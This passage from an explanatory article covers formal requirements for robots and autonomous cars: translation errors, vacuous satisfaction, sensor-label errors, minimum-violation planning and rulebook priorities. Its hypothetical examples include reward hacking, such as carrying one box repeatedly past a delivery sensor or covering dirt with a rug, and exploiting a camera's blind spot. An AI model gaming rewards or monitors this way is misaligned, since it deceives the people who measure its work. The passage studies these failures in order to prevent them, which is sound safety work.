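Claude and GPT-6 Astra ran in remote data centres, while the other two translators are small enough to run on a robot. Even the best result in the table is a wrong formula for about one command in 36. Schön and colleagues' translator builds each formula from a fixed set of options, so its output always has valid syntax, but it was still wrong on a fifth of the first set. A syntax check can't catch such errors.

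The instructions with new formula structures came from a benchmark in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026). Language models succeeded less often as the formulas became more complex. After people checked the benchmark's English sentences and rewrote 29.3 percent of them, the models' average success rate rose by about 10 percentage points. Some of the apparent translation errors therefore came from unclear English, which a robot's owner might also use.

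### Meeting a requirement by doing nothing

A robot that never moves never collides, so it satisfies G ¬collision. Conditional requirements have a similar weakness. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a system that must acknowledge every request but never generates a request, and so meets the requirement trivially, or "vacuously". In the warehouse, G(pickup ⇒ F station) requires the robot to take every box it picks up to the packing station, so a robot that never picks up a box satisfies it.

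Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes a test for this in learned policies. In the main example, a robot on a grid must reach a goal and avoid holes. If it ever enters an activation square, it must later visit a reset square:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act ⇒ F reset).

One path to the goal enters the activation square and then the reset square, while another avoids the activation square. Both take eight moves, satisfy the formula and earn the same reward. The test replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last part of the formula into G ¬act. If a path still satisfies the altered formula, it satisfied the original without relying on a reset. Only the path that avoids the activation square does so.

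For a whole policy, Bacchiani calculates the share of successful runs in which the requirement played no part, and compares it with the lowest share that any sufficiently successful policy could have. If a policy's share is 0.8 and the lowest possible is 0, the robot could have used the reset square but mostly learned to avoid needing it. If walls blocked off the activation square, the lowest possible share would be 1, and the environment would be the reason the requirement played no part.

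A more obvious test is to weaken the requirement, retrain the robot and see whether its behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead if the reward depends only on satisfying the formula. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal in both training runs. If the behaviour changes, the algorithm may just have found a different optimal policy.

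Designers can also check a formula before they have a robot. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a similar substitution to find parts of a formula that make no difference. For example, in "recharge within 90 steps or within 50 steps", the second part is redundant, which suggests that the designer meant something else.

Trivial satisfaction isn't always a fault, because a robot that never sets off an alarm doesn't need to reset it. The substitution test also doesn't flag a parked robot that satisfies G ¬collision. The test can only make this formula stricter by replacing "collision" with "true", and no behaviour can satisfy the result, so the requirement seems to matter whatever the robot does. The delivery reward is the better check here, since a parked robot receives no reward.

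### Loopholes that break no rule

A formula also doesn't cover failures the designer didn't think of. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that a robot can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. Suppose the warehouse counts a delivery whenever a box passes a sensor at the packing station. The robot could carry one box back and forth past the sensor while staying out of the forbidden zone and recharging on time. It would collect reward without delivering anything new, and a shield would not intervene because the robot would be breaking no constraint.

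The designer could add a requirement that each box pass the sensor only once, but would first have to discover the loophole. Singha's method is meant to limit the damage from unknown loopholes. It trains several estimates of each action's value and collects scores for the action from several annotators. Where the estimates or the scores disagree, it gives the reward less weight. In tests with simulated annotators, this reduced reward exploitation by up to 93.6 percent.

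The method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. If a cleaning robot covers dirt with a rug and every annotator sees a clean floor, they will all give it a high score. Because they agree, the method leaves the faulty reward in place.

### When the labels are wrong

A correct formula can still fail if the robot's sensors supply the wrong facts. As Bacchiani notes, labels are a formula's only connection to what happens in the environment. Suppose a camera detects whether the robot is in the forbidden zone, but a pillar blocks its view of one corner. If a shortcut runs through that corner, the robot earns more reward by taking it, and a shield that relies on the camera permits it. The robot would then have a recorded satisfaction probability of 1 while repeatedly driving through the zone.

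False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the camera wrongly reports an entry once in 10,000 steps on average, a robot that never enters the zone has only a 37 percent chance of finishing a 10,000-step shift with no reported entries. If the requirement sets a minimum satisfaction probability, a false alarm can also lead to a real violation, because once the shift counts as failed, staying out of the zone no longer helps meet the requirement.

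The designer can ignore isolated reports and count an entry only after two in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm during the shift is then about 1 in 10,000. However, the robot could enter the zone for a single step without the system recording it, and a dirty lens may cause many errors in a row. The designer can also extend the zone's boundary by the largest expected position error. This protects against small measurement errors, but it doesn't help in a corner the camera can't see, and it may close off a safe route.

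### Requirements that the robot can't meet

Suppose someone locks the door to the charging room. The formula GF charger still makes sense, but every policy now satisfies it with probability zero, so it can't be used to rank them. Planning software may simply report that the task is impossible. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) instead addresses how to find the closest requirement that the robot can meet.

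Another approach keeps the formula and minimises how much the robot violates it. Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this in four steps:

1. Relax the product of the robot's map and the formula's automaton, so that the automaton can change state even if the robot's current label doesn't allow it.
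2. Give each such change a violation cost, equal to the number of facts in the label that would have to be different to allow it.
3. Search for the collision-free path with the lowest value of distance + β · violation cost, where β is a large weight.
4. Divide the path into short sections and train a policy for each, with rewards for getting closer to the end of the section.

In one simulation, a car had to keep visiting three regions and its starting point in order, but obstacles surrounded the second region. An ordinary automaton would stay stuck at that step because the car could never reach the region. The relaxed automaton can move on with a penalty of 1, so the car can continue to the third region. The method performed better than the alternatives that Cai and colleagues tested, and the car satisfied the whole formula when they removed the obstacles.

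Like a penalty, the weight β sets a break-even point. If distances are in metres and β is 100, the planner skips a region when visiting it would add more than 100 metres to the path. The violation cost also gives every fact the same weight. Missing one visit to the charger adds 1 to it, and so does spending one step in an aisle where people work. A designer who wants to weight the facts differently has to decide how many missed visits are as bad as one step in the aisle.

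Earlier papers similarly treated the formula as a soft constraint. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) deals with uncertain surroundings, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) uses the expected total violation as a cost.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a robot can meet either of two requirements but not both. If a broken-down car blocks the lane, a self-driving car can't both stay in its lane and get past. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the general approach, in which a planner satisfies the most important parts of a specification when it can't satisfy the whole.

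Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this idea for the cars of their company, nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives 0 if the car complies and a larger number the more the car violates it. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above 45 km/h.

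The order can leave some rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. The car always has a best available option, even when every option breaks a rule.

Suppose a stopped car partly blocks the lane. One rule requires a gap of at least 1 metre when passing it, and another requires the self-driving car to stay in its lane. The car has three possible paths:

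| Path | Gap | Shortfall in the gap | Distance over the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Leave the full gap | 1.0 m | 0 | 0.6 m |

The car crosses the line by 0.6 metres if the gap has priority, and stays in the lane but passes with a gap of only 0.4 metres if the lane has priority. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with each order and got the corresponding behaviour. The car does not take the middle path under either order, although many drivers might.

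The priorities given to rules can lead a planner to choose a faster collision over a slower one. In another test, the planner detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault had a higher priority, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster collision for which the other driver would be to blame.

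Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that regulators should set the most important priorities after a public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Trade-offs between rules

To make the car take the middle path, the designer can give the two rules equal rank and combine them into one. Censi and colleagues allow any combination that increases with each violation. If the combined rule adds the squares of the two distances, the path that stays in the lane and the path that keeps the full gap each score 0.36, while the middle path scores 0.18 and is therefore the best. If the gap counts four times as much as the lane, the best gap is 0.88 metres. The designer therefore has to choose a weight again, as with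 a penalty in a reward function.

Even a strict order can require such choices. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out that strict ranking is too sensitive to small differences. If one path violates the top two rules by 3.005 and 100, and another by 3.006 and 2, the first wins because it violates the top rule by 0.001 less. Halder and colleagues therefore divide each rule's violations into bands and compare the band numbers.

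In their example with a broken-down car, avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, and progress ranks above staying in the lane. The collision rule has bands 0 and 1, progress has bands 0 to 6, and the lane rule has bands 0 to 3. Halder and colleagues turn the ranking into a single cost:

cost = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
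| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass but don't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, go farthest and don't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The weights preserve the strict order because the number of bands is limited. The lane rule can add at most 3, less than one band of progress adds, and the two lower rules together can add at most 27, less than a collision adds. The bands create the kind of minimum gap that Shah and colleagues' theorem requires.

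The trade-offs now depend on where the designer sets the limits of the bands. The path that goes farthest would win under the original strict order, but it makes only slightly more progress than the path above it in the table. Both fall into the same progress band, so the lane rule reverses the result. With narrower bands, the car would leave the lane for a smaller gain in progress. A weight within each rule also determines whether a brief, large violation is worse than a long, small one.

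Even with the bands, the car may violate lower rules severely to avoid breaking a higher one by a millimetre, because band 0 contains only perfect compliance. The designer could avoid this by relaxing the higher rule, for example by requiring a gap of 0.95 metres instead of 1.

Halder and colleagues use their planner only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a path that satisfies every rule. Because the new path breaks a rule on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it first. If neither does, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.
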